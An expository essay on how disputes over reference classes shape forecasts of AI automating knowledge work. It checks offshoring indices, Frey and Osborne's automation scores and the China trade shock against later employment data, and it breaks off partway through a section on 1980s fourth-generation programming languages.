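# How Disputes over Reference Classes Shape Forecasts of AI Automating Knowledge Work

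## Reference classes and what an automation forecast predicts

Forecasts of AI automating knowledge work try to predict how much of this work AI will automate and how soon. Knowledge work is paid work whose product is information or decisions, such as programming, accounting, law or analysis. Some forecasts address a narrower question, such as how many programmers the United States will employ in ten years. For either kind of question, forecasters often begin with past events that look similar, like earlier programming tools, the movement of office jobs abroad, or the spread of electricity through factories. They use the outcomes of those events as a starting estimate and adjust it for whatever seems different about AI. The set of past cases is called a reference class. There is no agreed way to choose one, and the choice can affect the forecast more than the adjustments do.

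The choice of reference class can greatly change a forecast for programmers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,717,800 software developers in 2025 (*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*). One forecaster might use the decades in which programming tools kept improving. Programming jobs rose from more than 300,000 in 1980 to above 700,000 in the dot-com boom, according to Fortune (2025), or by roughly half per decade. Another decade of that growth would mean about 2.6 million developers. A forecaster who sees AI as a new kind of offshoring would instead use 2000 to 2007, when the number of full-time programmers fell from 689,000 to 485,000, according to the series *Employed full time* in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. The same proportional fall today would leave about 1.2 million. A forecaster who expects AI to take over all of the work might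 use crafts that machines displaced. Wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread, according to *The AI Labor Debate*, Teddy Tawil's (2026) survey for the Carnegie Endowment. A similar decline would leave only a small fraction of today's developers.

None of these numbers should be accepted without adjustment. The years after 2000 included the dot-com bust as well as offshoring, and the growth after 1980 started from a small, young profession. Still, each number is based on actual events, and the two that can be used in a calculation differ by a factor of more than two.

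It also matters who counts as a programmer. The Bureau projects 1,892,600 software developers in 2035, up 10 percent. A separate, slightly older profile, *Computer Programmers*, covers 121,200 people who mainly write and test code to other people's designs. The Bureau projects that this group will shrink by 6 percent by 2034, partly because it expects companies to automate repetitive programming tasks and some tasks that need more skill to move to developers. The same shift of work can therefore appear as a loss in one occupation and a gain in the other.

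### How reference class forecasting works

The standard illustration comes from *Beware the 'inside view'*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to privately write down how long it would take to finish a draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

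Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, to think of other teams that had started from scratch and reached the same stage. Fox said about 40 percent of them had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years to finish the book. By then the Ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no one ever used the book.

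The story shows more than optimism, because Fox knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with this one, and had just given an estimate of about two years like everyone else. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, here the number of chapters planned and the time the first two had taken. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases.

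The inside view went wrong for reasons that would apply to many projects. The early chapters were easier than the later ones, and commitment was probably at its peak. Nor could anyone foresee the particular divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that held the work up. Each such event is improbable, but there are so many possible ones that some will probably occur. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, put the general fault this way: people treat their problem as unique, and so anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios while neglecting the statistics of the past. (Both terms have since picked up looser meanings. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* lists the contrast between reasoning alone and giving weight to other people's opinions, for instance, and notes that some writers would drop the words altogether.)

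As a procedure, the outside view has four steps.

1. Pick a class of past cases. Kahneman's was teams that had set out to build a curriculum from nothing and had reached a comparable stage.
2. Collect the outcomes and treat them as a distribution. For the curriculum teams this meant a 40 percent rate of failure and seven to ten years for the rest. How often an outcome occurs within the class is its base rate.
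3. Place the new case in the distribution. If all a forecaster knows about a case is that it belongs to the class, the best prediction is the typical outcome, which Kahneman calls the baseline.
4. Adjust for what is particular. Kahneman's example is guessing the height of a woman who lives in New York. The baseline is the average for women in the city, and it should go up on the news that her son is the starting center of his school's basketball team. Fox's "below average" made the curriculum forecast slightly worse than the baseline in the same way.

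Kahneman claims less for the episode than some people who retell it. Fox's survey was informal, and Kahneman calls the close match between the estimate of seven to ten years and the actual eight a "fluke". His general argument is only that a properly chosen class puts the forecaster somewhere near the right answer, so it depends heavily on choosing the class well.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large construction projects, turned the idea into a method for estimating costs. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) examines its first use on a real project, a review of the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. The promoters had forecast £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. According to the Wikipedia article *Reference class forecasting*, the reviewers used the record of past projects to calculate that £357 million would give an even chance of staying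 within budget, and £400 million an 80 percent chance. The line opened three years late and cost £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices. The outside view had moved the estimate in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. The reviewers had given one reason in advance, which was that the reference class did not quite fit. The standard corrections came from projects at the point of the final decision to build, and the tram had not got that far.

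Even within construction, the choice of reference class makes a large difference. Transport projects had average cost overruns of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 percent for roads. A planner who classifies a tram as a road project will allow for less than half the overrun of one who classifies it as rail. That choice is easy, since a tram runs on rails and the differences between the three groups are statistically significant. Most choices are harder, and Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions about the method's validity and limits remain even as its use has spread.

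### The reference class problem

John Venn pointed out in 1876 that any single thing has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, applied this to prediction. A forecaster has to put a future event into some class before using frequencies to give it a probability, and different classes will give it different probabilities.

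A passenger who wants to know the chance that tonight's flight will crash could look up the crash rate for all aircraft, for this model of aircraft, or for this airline over the past ten years. The flight belongs to all three classes, but their rates differ, and the passenger can't tell from the rates alone which one is right.

The usual advice, which follows Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable figures. This advice fails when two classes overlap and there are no figures for the overlap. Suppose an airline has an excellent record, an aircraft model has a poor one, and the airline has only just bought that model. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible even in such cases, contrary to the common view that none follows.

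We have records of how programmers fared when they received better tools, and of how occupations fared when a machine came to do most of the work. But the only case of programmers facing a machine that can write whole programs is the present one, which is still under way.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of the main rivals to the frequency interpretation of probability have reference class problems of their own. These include the subjective interpretation, which treats a probability as a statement of personal confidence. Most philosophers had treated the problem as one for people who define probability as frequency, and many thought it fatal to that view. Hájek's argument seems right for practical purposes. A forecaster who says "I'm 30 percent confident that programming jobs will halve" still has to decide which features of the situation should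 move that number and which past cases bear on it.

More data can help, up to a point. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) considers predictions about very many individuals at once. When two statistical models disagree, the individuals they disagree about form their own class, and the outcomes in that class can show that at least one model is wrong. This requires a great many outcomes, and nobody has thousands of completed automations of knowledge work to check against. Disputes about AI forecasts therefore tend to become what forecasters call reference class tennis, in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. To estimate how long a psychology textbook will take to write, for example, one person might cite all books, another all textbooks, and a third only psychology textbooks. Rules of thumb exist for choosing among these classes, but none settles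 the matter for everyone.

### Classes, analogies and trends

Much of what people call a reference class in arguments about AI is a single analogy. The weavers are one case, or one case and its close relatives. A single case gives no base rate, because it cannot show how often machines that do a craft's central task destroy the craft. It can show that this is possible, and Tawil uses the weavers this way to answer people who think technology always creates enough new work.

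Analogies between occupations can mislead even when the occupations are very similar. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) begins with two clerical occupations, one of them accounting clerks, that looked remarkably alike 40 years ago. Computers seemed likely to make both obsolete, but their fates diverged. Anyone in the 1980s who had used one to forecast the other would have made a bad forecast, even though the two matched closely on every visible feature.

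An analogy can suggest a mechanism to look for. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* uses bank tellers after the arrival of cash machines in this way. When a machine takes over the routine part of a job, people can give more attention to the rest, which becomes more valuable if it was what limited the quality of the service. A lower cost may also bring in customers who previously went without. A forecaster can then investigate whether AI will do the same for, say, tax advice, but the teller example alone does not make that likely.

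Extending a trend is another method, which uses only the case at hand and carries its past forward. It is a form of the inside view, though its numbers and curve can make it look like the outside view. Kahneman's team extended a trend when they estimated the remaining work from the time their first chapters had taken. People who extend a curve of AI performance have far more data than two chapters, but they also assume that what comes next will resemble what came before. The figure of 2.6 million developers above is partly a trend extension too, since it mostly carries forward the profession's own growth.

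### Capability, adoption and employment

The other source of confusion is what the forecast is about. Capability is what AI can do. Adoption is how far firms use it. The employment effect is what then happens to jobs. Tawil sets out the pessimistic case as a chain with a premise for each:

- Within a decade or sooner, AI will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions.
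- Employers will prefer it, and will lay off large numbers of people.
- New jobs will not make up for the lost ones.

Mass unemployment follows only if all of these premises hold, and people who reject that conclusion dispute different ones. Tawil counts Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek among the alarmed, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among the patient. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become capable so quickly, and expect unreliable systems and slow-moving organisations to delay adoption. Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen expect powerful AI and mainly dispute the last premise, because they think cheaper production will raise demand for human work.

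A forecast based on a precedent can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Cash machines could do what their makers promised, and banks installed them widely, so forecasts of capability and adoption would both have come true. But a forecast that subtracted the machines' work from the tellers' jobs would have missed the new demand and the reorganised work that came with them. Automated phone systems are decades old, yet TechInformed reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects telephone operator jobs to shrink by nearly 28 percent between 2025 and 2035 as companies use them. A forecaster could have been right about what these systems could do and that operator jobs would fall, but still have been wrong about the date by decades.

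Demand often determines whether higher output per worker raises or lowers employment. Tawil's example is a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one person to watch them. Output per worker rises but employment falls, since shoppers don't buy more groceries when the checkout changes. The relevant quantity is demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If AI doubles what each programmer produces and the price of software halves as a result, programming jobs hold steady only if customers buy twice as much. If they buy three times as much, jobs grow by half. A precedent in which people soon had all they wanted of the product is therefore a poor guide to a case in which demand keeps growing, even if the machines are similar.

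Many forecasts skip these links and go straight from exposure to jobs. Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or move elsewhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026) sorts US occupations into four levels. It uses three sources that compare AI's abilities with the content of jobs and two that record what people do with AI systems. The Bureau warned that the categories do not estimate adoption, productivity or worker replacement, and do not separate work AI takes over from work AI helps with. The categories are also relative, so "very high" means higher than other occupations. The three sources that compare abilities with job content assume AI no better than what was available in mid-2023, which is now a serious limitation.

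AI's potential and actual use can differ widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption potential* reports that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of computer and mathematical tasks, while actual use reached 33 percent. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use, and that the exposure measures disagree with one another.

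A high score also does not determine whether employment in an occupation will grow or shrink. Customer service representatives and web developers are both among the 206 occupations in the Bureau's top category. The Bureau projects that by 2035 there will be 5 percent fewer customer service jobs, a loss of 141,800, and nearly 4 percent more web developer jobs.

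## The offshoring forecasts of the 2000s

Some early exposure scores are now old enough to check against what happened to the jobs. The best known concern offshoring, the movement of work to another country, either to a branch of the same company or to an outside contractor. By the early 2000s the internet had made it practical to send office work abroad as well as factory work, and India had many graduates who spoke English. Forecasters began to publish estimates of how many American jobs might move abroad.

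People who see today's AI forecasts as a repeat of the offshoring scare have a strong case. In both cases, researchers scored occupations by what a new technology made possible, added up the jobs above some cutoff, and arrived at about a quarter of the workforce. Programmers, bookkeepers and call-centre workers ranked near the top both times. The offshoring warnings came from serious people, and offshoring was a real and growing industry. Yet ten years later, the occupations that had looked most at risk had grown about as fast as the others.

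### Blinder's index

In a 2006 article for *Foreign Affairs*, Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, made a rough guess that 42 to 56 million American jobs, or 30 to 40 percent of the total, were potentially offshorable. He had sorted jobs by industry, which was crude. Health care, for example, employs both nurses, whose work cannot move abroad, and insurance claims processors, whose work can. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder 2007) therefore redid the estimate by occupation.

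Blinder mainly asked whether a service could be delivered to the customer electronically without getting much worse. Skill had little to do with it, since taxi drivers and surgeons both have to be there in person, while typists and securities analysts do not. He and a research assistant read the entries for 817 occupations in O*NET, a database of what Americans do in their jobs, and asked up to three questions about each.

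1. Does the worker have to be near a particular place in the United States? If so, the job cannot move. This removed 533 occupations with 92.6 million jobs, including doctors, farmers and child care workers.
2. If not, does the worker have to be near the rest of the work unit? If the answer is again no, the job is "highly offshorable". This group had 59 occupations and 8.2 million jobs, including data entry and programming.
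3. If the worker does have to be with the unit, does the whole unit have to be in the United States? A factory does not, so almost all factory jobs went into an "offshorable" group of 151 occupations and 20.7 million jobs. An oil field does, and jobs like that went into a "non-offshorable" group of 74 occupations and 8.8 million jobs.

They then gave each occupation that could conceivably move offshore a score of up to 100. Programmers and data entry keyers got 100, telemarketers 95, bookkeeping clerks 84, accountants 72 and sales managers 26. The scores only rank the occupations, and Blinder warned readers not to treat them as probabilities.

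Blinder's range of 22 to 29 percent comes from three cutoffs for which jobs count as offshorable. Counting every job that scored above 50 gave 28.9 million, or 22.2 percent of US jobs in 2004. Lowering the cutoff to 37 raised the share to 25.6 percent, and lowering it to 26 raised it to 29.0 percent. Blinder thought the first cutoff was clearly too strict and the last possibly too loose. He was looking ahead "a decade or two". All three totals include nearly every US factory job. The highly offshorable jobs alone came to about 6 percent.

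Blinder knew that his scores were a matter of judgement and tested them in two ways. He built a mechanical index from five O*NET ratings, such as how much a job involves caring for others, and its ranking barely matched his own (a rank correlation of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement). He also hired a human resources professional to score the occupations independently, using the same data and criteria. Blinder reported that the two agreed on whether a job could move at all in roughly 80 percent of cases, but the counts in his paper work out at 73 percent. Among the jobs both considered movable, their rankings of which were most at risk had a correlation of only 0.38.

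Blinder wrote that he made "no estimate of how many jobs will actually be offshored". He expected only a fraction of the offshorable jobs to leave, much as the United States had kept some of its textile and steel jobs through decades of foreign competition.

Blinder's index did not predict job losses, but three months later, in *Offshoring*, Blinder (2007) wrote that he suspected tens of millions of jobs would be lost during a transition lasting decades. This was a gross figure, which ignores the new jobs that people would find, and he did not expect mass unemployment. He was arguing with economists such as Jagdish Bhagwati and Greg Mankiw, who saw offshoring as one more expansion of trade. Blinder agreed that the country as a whole would probably gain in the end, but thought the transition would be as disruptive as an industrial revolution.

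### Forecasts of actual losses

Forrester, a technology research company, forecast in May 2004 that 3.4 million US service jobs would actually move offshore by 2015, slightly up from its earlier forecast of 3.3 million. By its count, 315,000 had already moved by the end of 2003, less than 1 percent of the jobs in the affected categories, and it expected the total to reach 830,000 by the end of 2005. Its analysts surveyed companies, visited India four times, rated how easily each type of job could move, and drew a growth curve for each rating. Management Issues reported that the 2015 figure included 1.6 million office jobs and 542,000 in information technology.

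Forrester raised its near-term forecast by 40 percent but left the long-term one almost unchanged. Its analyst John McCarthy explained that the complexity of going offshore would still hold companies back (Rediff, 2004). Forrester sensibly allowed for slow adoption, which Blinder's index did not try to do.

Blinder pointed out that 3.4 million was a very small number in a workforce of more than 140 million. He also listed other people's estimates of the jobs that *could* move:

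- The McKinsey Global Institute said about 11 percent of private-sector service jobs worldwide, within about five years.
- Bardhan and Kroll also said 11 percent, but of all US jobs. They counted only occupations in which some offshoring had already happened or companies were planning it.
- Van Welsum and Vickery said about 20 percent of US employment, judging by how heavily each industry used information technology.
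- Jensen and Kletzer said 38 percent of US workers were in tradable occupations, judging by how geographically concentrated each occupation was within the country.

The choice of measure accounts for much of this spread. Using her version of the concentration method, Kletzer rated lawyers and judges 96 percent tradable and data entry keyers 7 percent, nearly the reverse of Blinder's ranking.

Forrester's forecast is hard to score because official data do not count the jobs lost to offshoring. Blinder thought it likely that fewer than a million American service jobs had been lost this way by 2007, and perhaps far fewer. If an American company opens an office in India to serve American customers, counting the lost jobs requires knowing whether the company would otherwise have hired at home. Even if the forecast were exactly right, the losses would have been hard to see in the totals. Moving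 another 3.1 million jobs between 2003 and 2015 means losing about 260,000 a year, while American employers shed roughly 30 million jobs in an ordinary year.

### What happened to the offshorable jobs

*Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), from the Washington think tank ITIF, responded to the *Foreign Affairs* article by arguing that Blinder had overstated the likely job losses by a factor of about ten. It said that fewer jobs were tradable than he thought, that companies would move fewer of those, and that he had left out the jobs America would gain by exporting services. But it too treated potential offshoring as a prediction, describing his thesis as one in three American jobs "being shipped overseas" when he had counted jobs that might move.

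The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared Blinder's list of 22 large occupations with employment data. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.7 percent between 2002 and 2005, and 18 of the 22 gained jobs. This was a weak test because three years is a short period and the list contained the largest occupations Blinder had scored, not the most offshorable. It included a group of business specialists whose jobs he had classed as ones that could not move offshore.

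The occupations that shrank included the two at the top of the list. Programmers lost 68,000 jobs, nearly 15 percent, and telemarketers lost almost 19,000. The Cato Institute blamed the telemarketers' losses mostly on the national "do not call" registry, which let people opt out of sales calls. It also noted that four other computer occupations on the list had gained 210,570 jobs, about three times as many as programmers had lost. Work seems to have moved between job titles, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the same to happen with AI.

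In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) matched Blinder's scores to employment figures for 414 occupations in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, to test whether occupations with higher scores had grown more slowly over the following decade. He found no statistically significant relationship, whether or not he weighted occupations by size, and also when he left out the jobs that Blinder had considered immovable.

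Adam Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers that gains from good news about remote work. But this part of the report used Blinder's published scores and public data, so anyone could repeat it. In 2007 Blinder had noticed that his scores had almost no correlation with the job growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was projecting for 2004 to 2014, and he took this as a reason for caution about the projections. The scores turned out to have no visible relationship with actual growth either.

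Ozimek found that the index had instead predicted the growth of remote work quite well. The share of Americans working from home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and it rose most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores, a relationship that was highly significant in all his models. Blinder had correctly identified the work that people could do from anywhere, but American companies mostly gave it to Americans working from home. Ben Casselman's *New York Times* article about the report was headlined "The White-Collar Job Apocalypse That Didn't Happen" (cited in the blog Simanaitis Says, 2019).

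Upwork's own data supported the same conclusion, though they are weaker evidence than the survey because they come from its own customers. American clients could hire from almost anywhere, yet they hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country. Ozimek attributed this partly to a shared language and culture. He also argued that quality matters more than cost in knowledge work, whereas manufacturing had moved abroad to cut costs. Cheaper workers were available abroad. Brinatti and co-authors found that on a global marketplace for remote work, the worker's location accounted for over a third of the variation in pay, and that pay was strongly related to the average income of the worker's country.

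Ozimek's test covers only about one decade of Blinder's "decade or two". Because it measures net growth, it would miss jobs that went abroad while rising demand created others in the same occupation. It also leaves out wages, which Blinder expected to fall for many service workers who kept their jobs. In his March paper, he had already found that pay in the most offshorable occupations was about 14 percent lower than education alone would predict. Still, if tens of millions of jobs had been moving abroad, growth in exposed and unexposed occupations should have started to diverge by 2017.

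### The manufacturing jobs that did go

While commentators worried about office jobs, imports from China were doing lasting damage to factory towns. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to the United States surged. In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) attribute the loss of 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the decline in that period, to this competition.

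Economists knew that some workers would lose, but expected them to adjust by finding work in other industries, moving to places with more jobs, or retiring while young people went into other work. Many expected the harm to show up as lower relative pay. In The New Bazaar's podcast interview *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), Ozimek recalls that Paul Krugman wrote at the time that it would probably appear as inequality. Ozimek admits that he also missed the regional damage.

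Autor and colleagues used annual Census records to follow places and people up to 2019. For each standard deviation increase in an area's exposure, manufacturing employment fell by 1.4 percent of the working-age population, or about one manufacturing worker in seven. Workers in the affected places became less likely to move away. Few went into other industries, and most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with slower earnings growth. More than half of the decline came from young people who never entered the industry.

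By 2013, these places had gained enough jobs in shops, schools, restaurants and health care to replace the manufacturing jobs they had lost. Most of the new jobs paid less, and they went largely to other people, many of them women, immigrants and young adults who had been children when the shock began. A forecaster who checked only total employment would have concluded that these places had recovered.

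Some economists dispute how many jobs were lost overall. AEI, a conservative think tank, cites research finding that rising US exports made up for almost all the China-related job losses between 1991 and 2011. Gains and losses were roughly equal at the regional level over the full twenty years. This doesn't contradict the finding about individual workers, since someone who lost a job in a furniture factory may not be the person who got a job in an export industry.

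Both precedents involved competition from cheaper foreign labour, in the same country and nearly the same years. The warnings about office work proved far too pessimistic, while the reassurances about factory work proved too optimistic. The factory job losses that devastated towns were only about half the size of the losses Forrester forecast for services. Their effects were severe because the jobs were concentrated in a few places and the workers had few alternatives, so a forecast of the number of jobs lost would have missed much of the harm.

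People now use the loss of factory jobs as a precedent for different views of AI. *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (Axios, 2026) uses it to show that a large sector can shed workers painfully while the national figures look healthy. *The gains will be substantial* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the economist Torsten Slok sees a close resemblance between those losses and the effects of AI, and considers it good news. *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) describes a professor who expects AI to do to cities what imports did to factory towns.

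The most detailed comparison is by Ozimek and two colleagues, in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock*. For imports, they used the 5 percent of workers, about 6 million people, in the industries that Chinese imports hit hardest between 1991 and 2007. For AI, they used scores from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and co-authors, which estimates the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could help people finish in half the time or less. Since no one knows what share leads to job loss, Ozimek's team tried several cutoffs. The comparison here uses their broadest AI-exposed group, workers in occupations where that share is at least half.

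| | Hit hardest by Chinese imports | Exposed to AI (broadest group) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the workforce | 5% | 27% |
| High school diploma or less | about 60% | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | about a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed areas, compared with the average area | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

These differences matter because the import shock hurt some workers and places more than others. Over the following 16 years, low-paid workers in exposed industries lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings compared with similar workers elsewhere. The best-paid third lost essentially nothing. Places with many graduates, such as Raleigh and San Jose, were among the most exposed but did fine. Ozimek and his colleagues conclude that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that came through the last shock well.

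This is a good argument against assuming that an AI shock would look like the China shock, but it is less convincing as a forecast. A well-paid worker who lost a factory job in 2003 could move into an industry that imports did not affect, and often into an office. If AI reduces hiring in many kinds of office work at once, educated workers may find it harder to switch industries as they usually do. Cardiff Garcia, who hosts The New Bazaar, raised a version of this objection. Ozimek answered that educated workers also recovered faster from the Great Recession and from the decline of coal, and that they have had lower unemployment since 1940. But none of those shocks fell mainly on educated workers.

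The Economic Innovation Group considers two worse cases, in which AI spreads much faster than imports did or displaces far more people. It thinks both unlikely, partly because data centres take time to build. It also points out that central banks can do more about a nationwide slump than about one confined to a few towns. But the group accepts that comparing AI with the China shock would be pointless if AI upended the labour market overnight. The precedent is therefore useful only if AI's effects stay within the range of past shocks, which people who fear mass unemployment doubt.

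### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

In a 2013 paper, published in a journal in 2017, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne used a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. Their widely cited result was that about 47 percent of US jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70 percent, which they called high risk. They thought automation would be limited by machines' difficulty with perceiving and handling objects in messy surroundings, creativity, and social intelligence.

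Like Blinder's, the number was an estimate of potential that many people took as a forecast. Fortune (2026) oversimplifies when it lists the claim that half of all jobs were "at risk" among alarms that came to nothing, because the ranking of jobs by risk can be checked as well as the total.

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared Frey and Osborne's scores with employment between 2019 and 2024. They could match only 70 occupations, drawn from lists of the jobs with the highest and lowest scores for usefulness of AI, so these are not a random sample of the labour market. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period. They do not claim that automation caused any of the changes in employment.

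On average, employment fell by 3 percent in the high-risk occupations and by 6 percent in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in the low-risk ones. Low-risk jobs did better, as the ranking implied, but high-risk jobs did no worse than moderate-risk ones. The high-risk average depends heavily on one outlier, the occupation of model, where employment grew by 131 percent although Frey and Osborne had given it a 98 percent probability of automation. Without models, average employment in the high-risk group would have fallen by about 6 percent, the same as in the moderate-risk group.

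Counting occupations instead of averaging them makes the differences look smaller still. Employment fell in 21 of the 36 high-risk occupations, 11 of the 18 moderate-risk ones and 8 of the 16 low-risk ones. Declines were most common among the ten matched occupations with a probability of 95 percent or more, eight of which shrank. Telemarketers fell by 51 percent, switchboard operators by 47 percent and telephone operators by 17 percent. Brokerage clerks and new accounts clerks also lost jobs. Among the other 26 high-risk occupations, half shrank, the same proportion as in the low-risk group.

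Blinder's scores followed a similar pattern in the early 2000s, when employment fell among programmers and telemarketers and grew in most of the rest. An occupation that is mostly one routine that a machine or a cheaper worker can clearly do is a reasonable candidate for decline. Further down the list, these scores have barely helped predict which occupations will shrink.

The ranking was also wrong about capability. Frey and Osborne gave writers and authors about a 4 percent probability of automation because they thought creative work was hard to automate. Writing is now one of the most successful uses of AI. Yet the number of writers and authors rose by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024, so a forecaster who trusted the score would have been right about employment over those years for the wrong reason. Broady and colleagues also found that wages grew most in the high-risk group, by 26 percent,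 perhaps partly because lower-paid workers left.

### An offshored job still has a worker

Offshoring is a weak precedent for AI in one serious respect, because an offshored job still needs a person to do it. A worker in Bangalore needs a salary, training and a manager, and may be asleep during the client's working day. The supply of people with the right skills is also limited. In 2007 Blinder noted reports that Indian firms such as Infosys, Wipro and Tata Consultancy were already running short of qualified staff and that pay was rising. As more work moved to India, companies had less to gain from moving the next job.

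An AI system may need no one in that job. It draws no salary, works at any hour and can run in thousands of copies without bidding up graduates' wages. The Economic Innovation Group acknowledges that replacing a laptop worker might be "as simple as installing and initializing the AI agent". AI has its own supply limits, though, and the group notes that prices of information processing equipment have been rising at their fastest pace since 1959. People still have to give the system its tasks and check the results, but one person may be able to check work that used to occupy several, whereas an offshored job usually needs about as many people as before.

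How much we can learn about AI from the failure of the offshoring forecasts therefore depends on why the jobs stayed. If companies kept them at home because foreign workers were hard to find, coordinate and manage, AI removes much of the obstacle. If they kept them because the work required knowledge of the firm and its customers that outsiders lacked, an AI system may lack it too. Ozimek's test can't separate these explanations, because the jobs would have stayed in the United States under either one.

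The technology that could have sent programmers' jobs to India instead let programmers work from home, and AI may likewise be used by the people it was expected to replace. But a tool that raises each programmer's output can reduce the number of programmers a company needs, which working from home does not do by itself.

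## Fourth-generation languages and predictions of the end of programming jobs

New tools have raised programmers' output since the 1950s, and for nearly as long people have predicted that the next one would make programmers unnecessary. The predictions of the early 1980s are the easiest to check, because they were about fourth-generation languages, which companies did buy, and because more than forty years of employment figures have accumulated since.

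### What a fourth-generation language was

The term "fourth-generation language" comes from a rough history of programming that Clarke (1991) sets out. In the first generation, programmers wrote machine instructions in zeros and ones. In the second, they used short names for much the same instructions. Third-generation languages such as COBOL, which businesses used for payrolls and accounts, let programmers write the steps in a form closer to the problem, and the computer translated them into machine instructions. But the programmer still had to work out every step. With a fourth-generation language, the user states the desired result and the system works out the steps.

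Suppose a manager wants the total salary bill for each department. In SQL, a language for asking questions of a database, the request is:

```
SELECT department, SUM(salary)
FROM employees
GROUP BY department;
```

A procedural program has to spell out how to get there, roughly like this:

```
sort the employee file by department
current = none
total = 0
for each record in the file:
    if record.department is not current:
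        if current is not none: print current, total
        current = record.department
        total = 0
    total = total + record.salary
print current, total
```

The last line is easy to forget, and a program without it leaves out the final department, a mistake that an SQL user cannot make. Information Builders' *FOCUS Language*, the manual for a well-known fourth-generation language, breaks the COBOL version of this job into ten steps and shows a four-line FOCUS request that does the same job.

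The difference is one of degree. Clarke illustrates it with a taxi ride, an example from the seminars of James Martin, the industry commentator who popularised the term. A passenger can specify every turn, name the cinema, or name only the film and let the driver find a cinema showing it.

Fourth-generation languages had no agreed definition. Martin wrote that a language should not count unless its users got results in at most a tenth of the time COBOL took, and vendors turned this remark into a definition. INPUT (1985), a market research firm, quoted with approval a critic who complained that any vendor could claim to sell a fourth-generation language and nobody had a basis for challenging the claim. Martin's test also biases any reference class built on it, because it excludes tools that fail to deliver the tenfold gain and leaves only the successes.

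### What Martin and others forecast

Martin's *Application Development Without Programmers*, from the early 1980s, was concerned with a shortage of programmers, although its title sounds like a forecast of mass unemployment. *A Productivity Analysis of Nonprocedural Languages* (Corcoran and Macmillan, 1982) cites the book for an estimate that the growth in computing would soon require as many programmers as California had people, about 24 million, when the United States had a few hundred thousand. According to *Fourth Generation Programming Languages* (Jacobson, 1986), Martin wrote in 1985 that the productivity of application development would have to rise a hundredfold in ten years, and that this could not happen with COBOL and similar languages. His solution was for people to make the programs they needed themselves.

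Companies did have this kind of problem. Corcoran and Macmillan give the example of a manager who needs a report for tomorrow's board meeting and finds that the data processing department has a two-year backlog.

Telephone networks had needed human operators for only 50 to 80 years, and Martin also predicted that programmers would be temporary in the same way. Clarke objects that the telephone system had always done one fairly simple thing, while programs do an enormous variety of things and were becoming more complex as companies connected them to each other. Once callers could dial, they no longer needed an operator for ordinary calls, but a manager who can produce a salary report still cannot write the payroll system that holds the salaries.

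Tebbutt (1981) went further in *The Last One*, a computer magazine review of a British program of that name, suggesting that it might be the last program a human ever wrote. The user picked actions from menus and answered questions about files and calculations, and five or six minutes later The Last One produced a BASIC program, usually 100 to 200 lines long. Tebbutt thought that anyone who did nothing but coding would have to change jobs. But he also expected cheap programs to persuade many more people to buy computers, creating more work in data processing than the tool destroyed. People kept writing programs, and the market grew as he had expected.

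In September 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv ran the headline "programming, a profession with no future". *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), an essay by a computer science teacher who kept the clipping, reports that the article quoted a specialist, Ezra Ben-Kochav, as saying that fourth-generation languages and similar tools halved project time. He also cited American studies showing that fewer students were choosing computer science because demand for people in the field was shrinking.

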